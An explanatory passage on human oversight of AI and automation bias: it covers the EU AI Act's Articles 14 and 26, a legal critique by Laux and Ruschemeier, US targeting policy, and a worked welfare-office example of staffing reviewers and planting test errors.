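Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

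These duties do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not have applied to Lavender.

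Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the law assigns these duties to the right parties. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the organisation using the system sets each person's caseload and influences how tired they get. The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Article 26, which sets out that organisation's duties, as covering it too. On that reading, an employer that bought a well-designed system but gave each overseer 1,000 cases a day could be breaking the law.

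Awareness may also do too little. Skitka's students overestimated how often their aid was wrong, yet they still relied on it too much. *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), a related experiment by Skitka and colleagues, found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Working in pairs reduced neither, which should worry an employer who relies on a second reviewer. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to print a warning. They think the law should require measures that reduce the bias.

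Proving a violation would be difficult, because one wrong approval does not show that the overseer deferred to the machine. In many cases, people can't agree on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if women's selection rate is at least 80 percent of men's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75 percent. An overseer who approves that list may have trusted the machine too much, or may reasonably think that one candidate makes little difference.

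Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on psychologists, who could examine the working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. Time stamps can reveal that an approval took two seconds, but not whether an overseer who took five minutes was paying attention. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that because the Act names only automation bias, providers may design systems that encourage people to reject good advice. They suggest that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to current research, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies.

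The legal duty to address automation bias also has a gap. A provider can sometimes classify its own system as not high-risk because it only supports a human assessment. The duty then doesn't apply, even though automation bias can occur in exactly this kind of use.

American policy on autonomous weapons is even less specific. The Pentagon's directive requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't specify how many targets one person may review or how long each review should take. It also concerns autonomous weapons, whereas much of the September testimony was about software that recommends targets to people. A person could approve every recommendation from such software and then fire an ordinary missile, without using an autonomous weapon.

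Anna Mysyshyn said at the hearing that an approval button does not prove control. According to Military Times, she wants tests to include realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt a system and investigators can trace its decisions. Joseph Chapa called for special training for people who work with AI in targeting and intelligence. Feldstein pointed out that the machine works within limits that people set, such as how many civilian deaths commanders accept.

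### A team that reviews 200 recommendations a day

Several of these practices can work together. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system that recommends stopping 200 people's payments each day, and four of the recommendations are wrong. Three officials review all 200. Each has five hours a day, which leaves 4.5 minutes per case. They catch 30 percent of the errors, so an average of 2.8 people a day wrongly lose their payments. These figures are invented.

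The office finds that a careful review takes 12 minutes and catches 80 percent of errors. It reorganises the work as follows:

| Daily work | Cases | Minutes per case | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing recommendations shown from the start | 180 | 12 | 36 |
| Deciding before seeing the recommendation | 20 | 20 | 6.7 |
| Reviewing planted errors | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Senior official's review of refusals | 13 | 20 | 4.3 |

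The work in the first three rows takes 44.7 hours, so the office needs nine reviewers, plus one senior official. Each reviewer gets at most 24 cases a day. If the system produces more recommendations than the team can take, the extra ones wait and the payments continue. Reviewers cannot approve a recommendation in the software until they have opened the claimant's latest documents.

Reviewers may refuse any recommendation if they give a reason. They correctly refuse about three a day and wrongly refuse about ten. The senior official has no savings target. She can overturn a refusal but must tell the reviewer why. She also asks each reviewer to talk her through one randomly chosen approval a week, which takes time in addition to the hours in the table.

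The office has 12 reviewers and senior officials in total. At any time, two of them are spending a month away from the screen, investigating claims from scratch and meeting claimants. Reviewers also learn when a claimant's appeal succeeds. These appeals provide realistic material for the planted errors. The software stops planted cases from reaching the payment system.

Having ten people on duty instead of three reduces the number of errors that get through from 2.8 to 0.8 a day, so each prevented error takes 3.5 extra days of work. The extra staff are worth hiring if the harm from wrongly stopping someone's payments outweighs 3.5 days' wages, as it easily could if a family loses its home. If most errors only delayed a small payment by a day, the office should probably choose a cheaper design.

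In a month of 20 working days, the team would review 200 planted errors. If it catches 160 of them, its true catch rate is probably between about 74 and 86 percent. Each reviewer sees only about 22 planted errors, and someone who catches 80 percent in the long run could, by chance, catch as few as 14 or as many as 21 in a month. The office should therefore use the monthly team result to set caseloads, but should not discipline anyone for a bad month.

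Rechecking a random sample of approvals would be much less informative. More than 3,700 approvals a month would include about 16 real errors, so a sample of 200 would contain fewer than one on average. The planted errors give an answer sooner, but it will be too optimistic if they are easier to spot than real ones.

The results can also help identify the cause of a decline. If reviewers still make good decisions before seeing the recommendation but miss more planted errors, they are probably deferring to the machine. If they get worse at both during a busy week and recover afterwards, the likely cause is workload. If they get worse at both over several years despite a steady workload, they may be losing skill, and the office should lengthen the periods they spend investigating claims themselves.

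Now suppose the system recommends stopping 400 payments a day. The same nine reviewers would have less than seven minutes for each case, even without practice or planted cases. The manager would have to hire more people, let cases wait or accept that more families will wrongly lose their income.
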